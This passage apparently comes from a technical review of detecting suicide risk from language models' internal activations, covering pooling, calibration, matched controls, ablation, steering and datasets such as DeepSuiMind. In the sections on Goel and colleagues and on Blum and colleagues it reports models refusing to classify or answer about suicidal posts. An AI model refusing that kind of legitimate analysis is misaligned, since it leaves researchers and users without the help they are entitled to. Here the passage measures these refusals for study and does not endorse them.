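Pooling combines the readings from many tokens into one score for the whole text. Suppose a ten-token message has readings of 6 and 2 on two tokens and zero on the others, including the last. The table gives the scores for this message alone and as part of a 100-token conversation whose other tokens all have readings of zero.

| Pooling method | Ten-token message | 100-token conversation |
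|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 6 | 6 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Last token | 0 | 0 |
| Highest average over ten consecutive tokens | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The maximum catches a single disclosure however long the conversation is, but every extra token is another chance for a false alarm. If 7 in 10,000 unrelated tokens exceed the threshold, and these errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.7% for a ten-token message and 50% for a 1,000-token conversation. The maximum also never falls, so a conversation that begins with a discussion of a novel that ends in suicide will still have a high score after an hour of questions about gardening.

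When Hollowell found the highest reading for each of the 171 emotions, 52.6% of these peaks were on numerals, punctuation, spaces or function words such as "the". For random directions the figure was 66%, so the problem is not specific to emotions. A patent for a combustion engine was among the top texts for both "desperate" and "surprised", but most of the top passages suited their emotion. Hollowell concludes that the directions reliably identify emotional passages but often peak on the wrong token within them.

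The mean is less sensitive to such spikes, but it dilutes the signal from a brief disclosure. With projections, negative values elsewhere in the text can also cancel that signal. Averaging suits short texts about one subject, such as the excerpts Zhu and colleagues used. They dropped the first token of each text because transformers often produce extremely large activations there. Those activations could dominate both the mean and the maximum.

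Last-token pooling works only if attention has carried the relevant information to the end of the text. If someone writes about farewell letters and then asks for a pasta recipe, the final token may contain little information about the letters. Taking the highest average over a short window avoids both dilution and single-token spikes, but it can miss risk that builds up slowly. A sentence about finding the dog a new home is most worrying when it follows a long discussion of being a burden, and a short window can't cover both.

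A threshold turns the pooled score into a yes or no. If three risk texts score 4.1, 2.8 and 1.9, and three controls score 2.0, 0.7 and −0.5, a threshold of 2.5 catches two risk texts with no false alarms. Lowering it to 1.5 catches all three but also flags one control. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of ordinary messages fixes the false-alarm rate at 1% for messages of that kind, but doesn't show how many disclosures the detector misses. The threshold needs to be reset whenever the model, layer, pooling method or typical text length changes.

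### Does a stronger reading mean greater severity?

A detector trained on yes-or-no labels won't necessarily rank severe cases above mild ones. *Beyond the Flag* (2026), which rates real posts on four levels of suicide risk, points out that passive thoughts and active planning both count as positive in a yes-or-no task. Training rewards the detector for separating both from the controls, and a blunt statement may be easier to separate than a quiet one. "I wish I were dead" could score higher than "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more", even though the letters suggest preparation.

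Zhu and colleagues measured a suicidality axis on passages that clinicians had sorted by symptom, but their data can't show whether the axis tracks severity. The median score was 1.40 for passages about suicidality, 0.91 for bodily symptoms and 0.85 for low mood. The axis therefore distinguishes kinds of symptom, although a quarter of the suicidality passages scored below 0.95. Passive death wishes and specific plans were in the same group, and the team had removed the severity ratings from the clinical questionnaires used to build the axis.

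Severity is hard to predict, even with classifiers trained on severity labels. *Interpretable Depression Detection from Social Media Text Using LLM-Derived Embeddings* (2025) trained classifiers to sort posts into four levels of depression. The best classifier, a logistic regression on vectors computed from a language model's summaries, was right 58% of the time. A language model that rated the posts directly, without examples, often failed to put the levels in the right order.

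Linear probes can read ordered levels from a model's internal features. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained probes on models that process images and text, using several tasks with ordered labels, none about self-harm. When the prompt described the scale, the rank correlation between the probes' predictions and the true levels was at least 0.756 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. With a neutral prompt, it was only 0.255 to 0.365 on one dataset. A probe for suicide severity might need both graded labels and a prompt that asks about severity.

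### Fear, calm and a painkiller dose

The best evidence that activation strength can track danger comes from a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Sofroniew and colleagues, which Anthropic published in April 2026. The team listed 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 12 stories on each of 100 topics. They told the model not to use the emotion's name or direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey it through behaviour, dialogue and circumstances. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent.

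Subtracting the average for all emotions from the average for one emotion gives a vector u. This can still contain patterns unrelated to emotion, so the team also recorded activations on neutral dialogues and found the main directions p₁, p₂, … along which they varied, enough to cover half the variance. Removing those directions gives the emotion vector:

v = u − Σₖ (u · pₖ)pₖ

To score a prompt, the team took the cosine similarity between an emotion vector and the activation at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. At that point the model has processed the user's whole message, and the token is the same in every prompt. Across eight test prompts, scores at the colon correlated with scores on the model's answer at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for scores at the end of the user's message. A score at the colon may therefore reflect the response the model is about to give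 as well as the user's situation. For example, the "loving" vector rose at the colon in all eight cases, whatever emotion the user had expressed.

In the dose experiment, a user mentions taking a painkiller for back pain, and only the stated amount changes between prompts. Anthropic's summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that activation of "afraid" rose and activation of "calm" fell as the dose went from ordinary to life-threatening.

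Changing only a number in the prompt is a better test than changing the words. If one prompt mentioned a headache and another an overdose, a feature for the word "overdose" could explain the difference. Here the words stay the same, and the amount is alarming only in combination with the drug. The vectors might still respond to large numbers in general. The best way to check is to use a prompt where a larger number is good news, because the fear vector should then become less active as the number rises.

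A second dose prompt gives some evidence that the "terrified" vector doesn't respond only to the size of the number. A cheerful user says the pain is gone and asks for help getting more of the drug, and the two versions differ by one digit in the dose. Early layers showed no clear difference at that digit. The vector was more active for the dangerous dose only in late layers, and the gap was largest just before the reply. The user sounds happy in both versions, so the vector can't simply be tracking the emotion the user expresses. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret its activity as the model's assessment of the situation.

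Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with six templates, including one that varied the number of hours without food or drink. Of the 24 trends (four emotions per template), 19 went in the expected direction. Guessing would get about 12 right, though the trends aren't independent, since "calm" and "happy" tend to move together. Twenty trends had a rank correlation stronger than 0.7 in either direction, so at least one strong trend went the wrong way. The effect may be weaker in other models, since Llama 3.1 8B had done best in an earlier screening of several open models (Hong's blog post, *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, 2026).

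The two studies' readings differ greatly in scale, ranging from about −0.08 to 0.08 in Claude and from −1.5 to 2.0 in Llama. Hong describes both as cosine similarities and attributes the gap to Llama's larger activations. But a cosine can't exceed 1 and doesn't depend on an activation's length, so the Llama values are probably projections that Hong's code didn't divide by that length. This should hardly affect the direction of the trends, because prompts that differ only in a number are likely to have final activations of similar length.

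Sofroniew and colleagues stress that their results don't show that the model feels fear or anything else. The vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the text the model is processing or about to write, not a lasting state, and they respond to fictional characters as well as to users. The team tried to train a probe for a speaker's persistent emotional state, but its top matches in ordinary documents had little recognisable emotional content. The evidence is also limited for detecting suicide risk, because the painkiller prompts describe physical danger to someone who wants pain relief and don't test whether any reading rises with the wish to die.

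### From strength to probability

Activation strength is easy to confuse with three other quantities. The probability of risk is the share of messages with a given reading whose writers are at risk. Clinical severity is how serious that risk is, including how close the person may be to acting. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer when asked whether the writer is at risk. For example, "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide" may produce a strong reading and a confident "no" from the model. The sentence about the dog may produce a weak reading even if its writer has a suicide plan.

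Calibration links strength to probability using labelled messages that played no part in building the detector. The simplest method sorts them by score and counts. If clinicians judge that 80 of 1,000 messages scoring between 2 and 3 are disclosures, a new message in that range has a probability of about 8%. With fewer labels, researchers can fit a curve instead:

p(disclosure) = 1 / (1 + e^−(αs + β))

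Here, s is the pooled score, and α and β are constants fitted to the labelled messages. With α = 1.5 and β = −5.5, a score of 2 gives a probability of 8% and a score of 4 gives 62%. The detector is well calibrated if, among new messages given a probability of 62%, about 62% are disclosures. A probe's own probabilities are usually poorly calibrated outside the laboratory, because researchers often train probes on equal numbers of risk and control texts, whereas real disclosures are rare.

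Calibration doesn't help a detector distinguish between messages. If the novel and the farewell letters get the same score, they also get the same probability. Calibrating for severity requires graded labels and a separate β for each level, and it works only if scores rise with severity. Zhu and colleagues leave this step to future work. They also warn that agreement with clinicians does not establish clinical validity, since they checked none of their scores against diagnoses or patients' later outcomes. A detector calibrated on clinicians' labels estimates the chance that a clinician would call a message a disclosure, which may be quite different from the chance that its writer will attempt suicide.

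## Testing whether a feature tracks risk or only words

Posts by people at risk often contain the word "suicide", sound sad, come from a support forum and discuss suicide as a topic. A feature that responds to any one of these properties can therefore score well on a typical dataset. The texts that activate a feature most strongly rarely show which property it responds to, because they tend to have all of them. *Beyond Accuracy* used such texts to interpret its classifier's features, taking the 100 samples with the highest activations for each. Matched controls, which have some of the properties and lack others, are more informative. Researchers also change the feature inside the model to test whether it affects the model's answer, because a feature can track risk without doing so.

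### Rival explanations of a high reading

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of readings on the four example sentences.

| If the feature tracks | Letters | Novel | Commute | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The word "suicide" | Low | High | Low | Low |
| Negative tone | High | Some | Some | Low |
| Informal first-person style | High | Low | High | High |
| Suicide as a topic | High | High | Low | Uncertain |
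| The writer's own risk | High | Low | Low | High |

The commute sentence is the only one that separates the writer's own risk from first-person style. Four sentences are too few for a reliable test, so researchers need many pairs of texts that differ in one respect. "I have written the letters and I don't want to be in this job any more" shares most of its words with the disclosure but is about resigning. A feature that tracks risk should activate much less on it than on the disclosure. "The museum has a room on the history of suicide prevention" tests the opposite case, a neutral text that contains the keyword.

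In *Reading Between the Signs*, Blum, Liscio and colleagues (2025) built a dataset from a Dutch support forum for adolescents. Among posts that users had tagged with terms such as "suicidal thoughts", annotators found suicidal ideation or behaviour in 569 and none in the other 138, which served as keyword-bearing controls. The team then added 1,300 random control posts that had no such tags and none of several suggestive phrases. A Llama-3-8B model trained on these labels had an F1 of 0.96 overall and 0.88 on the 138 tagged controls. Since none of those 138 posts contain ideation, an F1 of 0.88 means that the model wrongly flagged about 21% of them. Its overall precision and recall imply a false-alarm rate of only about 3% across all 1,438 controls.

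A rule that flags every tagged post would do nearly as well as the trained model on this dataset. By construction, it would find all 569 suicidal posts, and 80% of the posts it flagged would be suicidal. Its F1 for the suicidal posts would be 0.89, compared with about 0.91 for the trained model.

The same problem affects AUROC, because easy controls can hide poor performance on hard ones. If 90% of the controls are random posts, with an AUROC of 0.99, and 10% are neutral texts that mention suicide, with an AUROC of 0.60, the combined figure is

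0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.95

Researchers should therefore report a separate AUROC for each kind of control.

To test whether a feature is responding only to sad tone, the controls should be posts by people who are depressed but not suicidal. *Quantifying depressive mental states with large language models* (2025) found depression-related patterns in the activations of a 7-billion-parameter model as it processed 422 people's written answers to a depression questionnaire. These patterns also predicted how severe a person's suicidality was, so a feature that tracks only depression would give suicidal people higher readings on average. The control writers therefore also need to be about as depressed as the suicidal writers. Otherwise, the difference in readings could be due to the severity of their depression.

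Researchers can also remove the overlap between the two directions. If v is the suicide direction and u the depression direction, both of length one, the part of v that is perpendicular to u is

v − (v · u)u

If the suicide and low-mood directions are unit vectors with a cosine of 0.6, the part of the suicide direction perpendicular to low mood has a length of 0.8. If that part still separates suicidal posts from depressed ones, the suicide direction probably contains more than low mood. Perpendicular directions can still give correlated readings on real text, so this test doesn't replace the depressed controls.

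When each label comes from a different forum, a detector can learn the forums' styles instead of the risk. *Performance Evaluation of Deep Learning Models on Suicide Ideation Detection*, in a student journal, used 16,000 posts from the Reddit forums r/SuicideWatch and r/teenagers. Even a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no rules, reached an AUROC of 0.95. The two forums differ in their subjects, their conventions and probably their users' ages, so a high score is weak evidence that a model detects suicidal thoughts. A better design takes both groups of posts from the same forum, as Blum and colleagues did, and then tests the detector on a different forum.

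Third-person accounts help separate the topic from the writer's own risk. "She has written the letters and she doesn't want to be here any more" keeps the topic and tone but moves the risk to someone else. A feature that tracks the writer's own risk should activate less strongly than on a first-person version, while one that tracks suicide as a topic should hardly change. Researchers need to decide beforehand which result they want, because a person describing a friend's crisis may also need help.

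Human checks of the control labels are also important. *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky* (2026) compared a language model's labels for social media posts with human judgements. Most of the model's errors on suicidal ideation were missed cases, especially short posts, indirect wishes to die and remarks that depended on context. If such posts end up among the controls, a feature that correctly responds to them will appear to raise false alarms.

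Translation tests whether a feature depends on English spelling. For example, unit 12239 in Llama-3.1-8B promotes fragments such as "suic", so the Dutch word "zelfmoord" is a better test of it than the French "suicide", which is spelled the same as the English word. On a related topic, *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* found that SAE features for toxic language worked in other languages without further training.

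These tests should use internal readings as well as the model's answers, because the language of the question can matter more than the language of the post. Blum and colleagues also asked an untrained Llama-3-8B chat model whether the same Dutch posts were suicidal. It found 34% of the suicidal posts when instructed in English and 2% when instructed in Dutch. These figures were low partly because the model often refused to answer, and a refusal doesn't show whether its activations distinguished the posts.

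### Removing a feature or adding to it

Matched controls show what a feature responds to. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the model's activations as it runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains that a good account of a component should predict what happens when researchers remove or activate it.

Ablation removes a feature. For a direction v of length one, the simplest version subtracts the activation's projection:

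h′ = h − (h · v)v

The activation (2, 2) has a projection of 2.8 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). Subtracting 2.8 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.32, −0.24), which has a projection of zero. For an SAE feature, researchers can subtract its strength times its direction, fᵢdᵢ.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the size of the push.

Suppose a model answers "yes" when asked whether a disclosure is suicidal, but "no" after researchers ablate a feature. The original answer then depended on something along the feature's direction. If steering along that direction makes the model answer "yes" about a gardening tip, the direction can change the answer, but the model may not use it on ordinary text.

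Neither result shows what the feature tracks. A model might need a feature for the word "suicide" to classify posts that contain the word, so ablating that feature would impair detection on most datasets. The ablation should have little effect on detecting the disclosure about the letters, which doesn't contain the word. Researchers therefore need to combine interventions with matched controls.

Both methods also need a random-direction control, since any change to the activations may disturb the answer. The random change must be the same size as the real one. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, an activation of length 64 has a typical projection of only 1 on a random direction. If its projection on the suicide direction is 10, ablating a random direction removes only a tenth as much, which would make almost any feature look important by comparison.

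*Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of each ablation with the average effect of ablating ten random sets of components, matched in number and type. The random sets come from all layers, so a large effect could partly come from ablating a sensitive layer. Random SAE features are also a weak control because most are inactive on any given text, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. A stricter control uses other features from the same layer that are about equally active on the same texts.

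The number of random draws also matters. A suicide feature that is no more influential than random ones still has a 1 in 11 chance of having the largest effect when compared with ten of them. With 19 draws, that chance falls to 5%.

Goel and colleagues found that adding clinicians' guidance to the prompt shifted two models' activations along a refusal direction. To test whether this shift caused fewer refusals, they reproduced it without the guidance on a set of Reddit disclosures that included every one the model had refused. Refusals fell from 35.3% to 15.2% in Phi-4-mini and from 34.0% to 14.9% in Llama-3.1-8B. Random shifts of the same size had no such effect in Phi-4-mini, but in Llama they reduced refusals about as much as the real shift. The experiment therefore supports a role for the refusal direction only in Phi-4-mini.

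The team also ran the reverse test, cancelling the shift while the guidance was still in the prompt. Refusals rose from 1.7% to 10.5% in Phi-4-mini and stayed at 0.5% in Llama. An effect that appears in both directions and exceeds the random control is much stronger evidence than a single drop in refusals.

### How interventions mislead

An intervention can produce activations that the model never has on real text, and its behaviour then may say little about how it normally works. Suppose ordinary text has an average projection of 1.2 on a direction, with a standard deviation of 0.8. Setting the projection to zero puts it 1.5 standard deviations below average, so the ablation has made the text unusual instead of neutral. Mean ablation avoids this by setting the projection to the ordinary average μ₀:

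h′ = h − (h · v − μ₀)v

Steering can push an activation much further out of range. Adding 10 × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 2) gives (8, 10), whose projection is 12.8, or 14.5 standard deviations above average. The activation's length also grows from 2.8 to 12.8. If layer normalisation scales it back to its old length, the original (2, 2) shrinks to 22% of its size. A large push in any direction can therefore obscure the information the activation held about the message. It is safer to limit α so that the projection stays within the range found in real disclosures, and to check that the effect grows steadily within that range.

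Steering a feature can damage the model in a way that looks like a specific effect. *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), which used five language models to judge how steering changed a model's writing, calls random-feature controls "non-negotiable". The judges tended to classify incoherent text as "confusion", so a feature that only made the writing incoherent could be mistaken for a confusion feature. In suicide detection, a damaged model that answers "yes" to everything would detect every disclosure, but testing it on the novel and the commute would expose the damage because it would answer "yes" to those too.

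Steering along a direction can also change the answer by a route the model doesn't normally use. Suppose the direction combines two parts, one that varies with suicide risk but doesn't affect the answer, and another that affects the answer but is normally constant. The projection will track risk, and changing it will change the answer, even though neither part does both. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), on separating steering from mechanism, cites work on this kind of illusion. It also cites research on self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for an ablated one. Because of self-repair, an ablation that has no effect is only weak evidence that the model wasn't using the feature.

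Researchers often skip tests that could expose such problems. *Position* (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that eight fully or partly treated success on a validation metric as proof of a causal claim. None included a test designed to falsify its claim.

### A study that starts with a validation gate

A study of suicidality detection co-authored by Mike Banad first checks whether the model can do the task at all. It uses a validation gate, analysing the model's internals on a task only if the model beats a word-based baseline. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct passed the gate for binary detection, which is deciding whether a text is suicidal, but failed on implicit suicidal ideation in DeepSuiMind, the collection of synthetic posts by Li and colleagues.

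The gate keeps researchers from explaining an ability that the model doesn't have, or that vocabulary alone could account for. But a model that fails the gate may still represent implicit risk in its activations and not use it when answering. The result also depends on the baseline, which can be very strong when the suicidal posts share unusual vocabulary. Beating a word-based baseline doesn't rule out that the model is relying on sad tone or forum style, so the study needs further controls.

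For binary detection, the study identifies a suicidality feature in the middle of the network. Its tests include ablating the feature, to see whether the model's answer depends on it, and comparing suicidal texts with depressive ones, to see whether low mood could explain the readings. The strength of this evidence depends on how the ablation's effect compares with that of random ablations, and on whether the depressive texts are as severe as the suicidal ones. Even with a depression control, the feature may track the topic of suicide rather than risk, since a novel about suicide and a personal disclosure share that topic, while a depressed person's post may not mention it.

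The feature recurs in three model families, which makes it less likely to be an accident of one training run. But different families learn from similar web text and could all learn the same feature for forum style. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of translation in the Gemma 2 and 3 models, gives another reason for caution. Of 22 features that met a strict discovery criterion, only one had robust causal effects across languages.

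Steering had a nonspecific effect in the gated study, so it doesn't support the idea that the feature alone controls the model's judgement, but the feature could still play a real role in detection. Suppose a model answers "yes" when the strengths of a topic feature and a first-person feature add up to at least 1.5. A disclosure has a strength of 1 on both, totalling 2. Ablating the topic feature reduces the total to 1 and changes the answer to "no". The commute sentence has only the first-person feature, so its total is 1. Adding 0.4 to its topic feature gives 1.4, and the answer stays "no". Adding 2 changes the answer to "yes", but it would do the same for a recipe, which has neither feature. In this example, ablation has a specific effect on disclosures, while the first steering strength is too weak to change the answer and the second is too strong to be specific.

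The study also found that smaller models represent suicidality, but that this representation appears to affect answers only in larger models. A feature that reliably tracks suicidal text in a small model may therefore be a poor guide to what the model will answer. Small models also have more trouble following instructions and answering in the required format, so the difference may not be specific to suicide. Asking the same models an equally difficult question about a harmless topic would help to test this.

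Research that examines only models' answers suggests that size matters mainly up to a threshold. *Beyond the Flag* discusses a 2026 study by Kalinich and colleagues of models with 270 million to 70 billion parameters, and attributes much of the variation to whether a model has the minimum ability the task requires. Above that level, the differences can be small. In the paper's own tests, GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.509 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini had 0.489.

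### How DeepSuiMind was made

Li and colleagues based DeepSuiMind partly on the Death/Suicide Implicit Association Test, which measures how quickly people pair words about themselves with words about life or death. They turned its associations into writing instructions for a language model. These included expressing subtle identification with death, showing detachment from life's pleasures, and reflecting on someone else's death in a way that hints at the speaker's own wish to disappear.

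For many posts, the instructions also included one of twelve sources of distress, such as unemployment, bullying or grief. Half the time, a program added one or two distorted thought patterns, such as treating a small setback as total failure. Some posts drew on themes from real Reddit posts that psychiatrists had labelled as suicidal ideation. The instructions asked for casual language and said not to mention death directly. The posts that two annotators accepted as suicidal average 254 tokens, far longer than the sentence about the dog.

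The dataset is useful for testing whether a feature responds to risk when the usual keywords are absent. But every post in it is a positive case, so it can be used only to measure how many such posts a detector finds. Measuring false alarms or AUROC requires controls from another source, which may differ from these posts in length, style and subject. The writing instructions mention details such as warm coffee and blank screens, which may recur across the posts. A classifier could learn to recognise these details, or the language model's style, without detecting suicidal thoughts.

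This may help explain why results on the same posts differ so much. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) reports an F1 of 99.7% on DeepSuiMind, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to beat a word-based baseline. Both results would make sense if the posts are easy to tell from the controls by their vocabulary, because a classifier trained on them would then be nearly perfect, and so would the baseline that Llama had to beat. The best remedy would be to generate controls with the same instructions, including the same sources of distress and distorted thoughts, but without the wish to die.

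The scores that Li and colleagues published measure how well models reply to posts, not how well they detect risk. GPT-4 judged each reply and counted it as suitable only if it met several conditions, including encouraging the person to seek real-world support. Llama-3.1-8B gave suitable replies to 39.8% of the posts. When the team added a hint that the person was expressing concerns about purpose and belonging, the share of suitable replies fell in six of the eight models, and in DeepSeek-R1 it dropped from 60.8% to 34.3%. The hint should have raised the scores if missed risk were the only reason they were low.

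Synthetic posts have a more basic limit, because no person at risk wrote them. The labels record what annotators recognised as suicidal, and the indirect language a model generates may be more obvious, or more literary, than what people at risk write. DeepSuiMind also counts its posts about someone else's death as suicidal, but another dataset could use similar accounts as third-person controls, and a detector can't match both sets of labels.

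Performance can also fall when people write the test cases. ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail* describes an open detector with an F1 of 0.99 on 1,200 synthetic examples it hadn't seen in training. On a smaller set of indirect and coded messages written by hand, the detector found about 89% of the cases.

*VEILED-SH* (2026) built a newer dataset by having language models rewrite 1,022 prompts from five public datasets on suicide in indirect language. Researchers can compare a feature's reading on each original and its rewrite. If the reading is much lower on the rewrite, the feature probably depends on explicit wording. However, the rewriting may also change the severity of a case, and one candidate model failed the project's check for this. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the quality of the rewrites, some of which Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced, so the paper warns of possible bias towards the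 same model family.

### Why a middle-layer feature can coexist with late-layer probes

The feature in the gated study is mid-network, while Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros found that self-harm probes work best in the last layers. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a probe and an ablation measure different things. A late probe can combine a middle-layer feature with whatever later layers add.

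Suppose a middle-layer feature separates risk texts from controls with a Cohen's d of 2, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.92. If later layers add an independent signal with a d of 1, the best combination of the two has a d of √(2² + 1²), or 2.24, and an AUROC of 0.94. A late-layer probe that uses both signals therefore does better than the middle-layer feature alone, even though that feature provides most of the separation.

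Ablation works better in earlier layers for a different reason. A feature in the middle of the network can influence all the layers above it, while one in the last layer can affect only the final step in predicting the next word. Even if late layers are the best place to read a signal, ablating it there may do little to change the model's judgement.

The studies also differ in their models and methods. To compare the two results properly, researchers would have to train probes and ablate features at every layer of the same model, on the same texts. If the ablation effect peaked in the middle layers while the probes kept improving up to the last layer, both findings would hold.

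## Whether the model registers risk, and whether its answer shows it

In the weakest sense, a model registers risk if a probe can read the risk from its activations. In stronger senses, the model also uses that information or can report it. These stronger claims need different kinds of evidence, not just a higher AUROC. A model may register risk in one of these senses and still give an answer that doesn't reflect it. Researchers use the term "knowledge-action gap" for the difference between what they can read from a model's activations and what its answers show.

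### Five claims of increasing strength

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can decode risk from the activations | New risk texts score above controls |
| The decoded signal is specific to risk | Risk texts also score above matched controls, such as sad posts and novels about suicide |
| The model uses the signal | Removing it changes the answer more than an equally large random change does |
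| The signal can be wrong about risk | A wrong reading leads to a wrong answer, and correcting the reading corrects the answer |
| The model can report the signal | Changing the signal changes the model's report, even when the text stays the same |

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three criteria for representation from the philosophy of cognitive science and explains how to test them on language models. Under these criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the model uses that information for its task, and if the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. When the property is a person's risk, specificity and report are additional requirements.

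Decoding is the easiest claim to establish. Harding measures information as

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the label, h is the activation and H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If half the texts are risk texts, H(Z) is 1 bit. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen the activation, and a probe's average loss on new texts can't be lower than that. A loss of 0.3 bits therefore shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the label.

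Decoding a risk label from a model's activations reveals little about the model, because the message itself carries at least as much information about the label. Processing can make that information easier to extract, but it can't add any. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, adds that probes can decode a good deal even from networks with random weights. It concludes that probing supports relative claims, such as how easily a property can be extracted, better than absolute claims about the quality of a representation. Control tasks, which measure how much a probe can memorise, are one basis for such comparisons.

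Belinkov also points out that researchers must choose in advance which property to probe for, and that a dataset is an imperfect stand-in for a task. For example, a self-harm label may cover news and fiction as well as disclosures.

The main limitation Belinkov identifies is that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the same information. In one experiment in Belinkov's review, probes could decode a property even though it had the same value in every training example and so couldn't help the model with its task. Experiments that change activations have given mixed results. In one, using a probe to adjust a model's activations improved the model's handling of singular and plural verbs. In another, removing properties that probes could decode well didn't necessarily reduce the model's performance much.

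In Harding's test of whether a model uses information about a property, researchers reduce that information in an activation, leave the rest of the activation unchanged, and check whether the model does worse. Such an edit is hard to make cleanly because nobody knows exactly how the later layers extract the information. A probe only approximates those layers, so Harding requires the edit to reduce the information available to every plausible probe. The same activation also carries other properties, so an edit that removes signs of risk may also remove signs of distress, and the missing distress could explain a worse answer. So far, the evidence that models use information about suicidality comes mainly from larger models.

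### When a state is wrong

Harding illustrates misrepresentation with a grammar task. Suppose BERT, an older language model, wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it treats "waltzes" as a verb. If the researcher is right, changing the activation to mark the word as a noun should correct the judgement. A similar test would work for risk. If a model answers "This commute is killing me" with a crisis line number because its internal risk reading is high, lowering that reading to the level of an ordinary complaint should produce an ordinary reply.

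The concept of misrepresentation helps distinguish a risk feature that makes mistakes from a topic feature that doesn't. Suppose a feature is equally active on "I have written the letters and I don't want to be here any more" and "The novel ends with its narrator's suicide". It could be a topic feature that is right about both sentences, or a risk feature that is wrong about the novel. The readings alone aren't enough to tell which. For Harding, a state is incorrect if it leads later layers to process the input as though the input had a property it lacks. The feature functions as a mistaken signal of personal risk if its high reading on the novel makes the model offer the user crisis support, and as a correct signal of the topic if that reading makes the model discuss suicide in fiction.

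Some philosophers doubt that misrepresentation should be a separate criterion. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for the study of beliefs. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, objects that a system can fail with a correct representation and succeed with an incorrect one. A driver with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if they consistently hold it the wrong way round. Someone who drives only on highways can do well with a map that gets everything else wrong. Yetman instead requires that the system can exploit the information a state carries about a feature, that doing so enables robust behaviour related to that feature, and that the state plays a causal role in the behaviour.

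The two accounts also differ on how widely a representation must apply. Harding ties each claim about representation to a task, so a model might represent risk when it classifies posts but not when it replies to a user. Yetman argues that a representation should help to explain behaviour across many tasks, just as a city map should help with any journey in the city. Harding's version has a practical advantage for safety because it discourages researchers from assuming that a feature found with a classification prompt also influences conversations. Yetman's map example shows how a model could represent risk accurately and still respond badly.

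The word "information" also poses a difficulty. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that something is the case only if it is the case. This definition rules out both false information and misrepresentation. Mutual information avoids the problem because it requires only a correlation, so a feature that is usually active on disclosures carries information about them even if it is sometimes active on a joke.

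### Reporting, understanding and concern

If a user asks whether a message sounds suicidal, a model can answer from the text without reporting anything about its own activations. To test whether the answer reports the internal signal, researchers would have to change the signal while keeping the text the same. A failure to report isn't conclusive either, because something other than the signal may determine the answer. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) concludes that a model's ability to put an internal belief into words can vary independently of whether that belief drives its actions.

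Even if all five claims were true of a model, they wouldn't show that it understands a person's situation or is concerned about it. A talking smoke alarm meets a crude version of each claim. Its sensor carries information about smoke, and a good one distinguishes smoke from steam. The alarm uses that signal, can be set off wrongly by burnt toast, and announces what it has detected. Nobody thinks the alarm worries about the people in the house. Language models are vastly more complex, but the five claims alone don't show that they are concerned either.

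Harding's criteria apply to components of a system, not to what the system as a whole thinks. Yetman takes no position on whether a model's representations amount to beliefs, knowledge or understanding. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* has stricter criteria for belief, including accuracy, use, coherence between related beliefs and uniformity across subjects. A model could meet these criteria and still not care what happens to the user. Emotion features don't show that it cares either, since Sofroniew and colleagues stress that a rising "afraid" vector doesn't show that a model feels fear.

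### Hazards a probe found and the answers missed

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest attempt to measure the knowledge-action gap in a medical setting. The study used 400 short clinical cases, of which physicians judged 144 to contain a hazard and 256 to be benign. The hazards ranged from severe allergic reactions to privacy problems. The researchers instructed Qwen 2.5 7B, an open chat model, to act as a triage assistant, say whether each case contained a hazard and recommend what to do. A program then searched the model's answers for phrases such as "call 911" and "call your doctor".

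Linear probes separated hazards from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2% at the best layer, but the program found a suitable phrase in the answers to only 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%). Basu and colleagues describe this difference of 53 percentage points as a gap between knowledge and action.

They then tried four ways of correcting the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts, which researchers can switch on or off. The other three changed Qwen's activations. One of these raised SAE features associated with hazards. The other two, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", were the same step applied at two neighbouring layers, adding the average difference between caught and missed hazards to the last token's activation. The table shows the main result for each method.

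| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Caught hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| SAE feature steering | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

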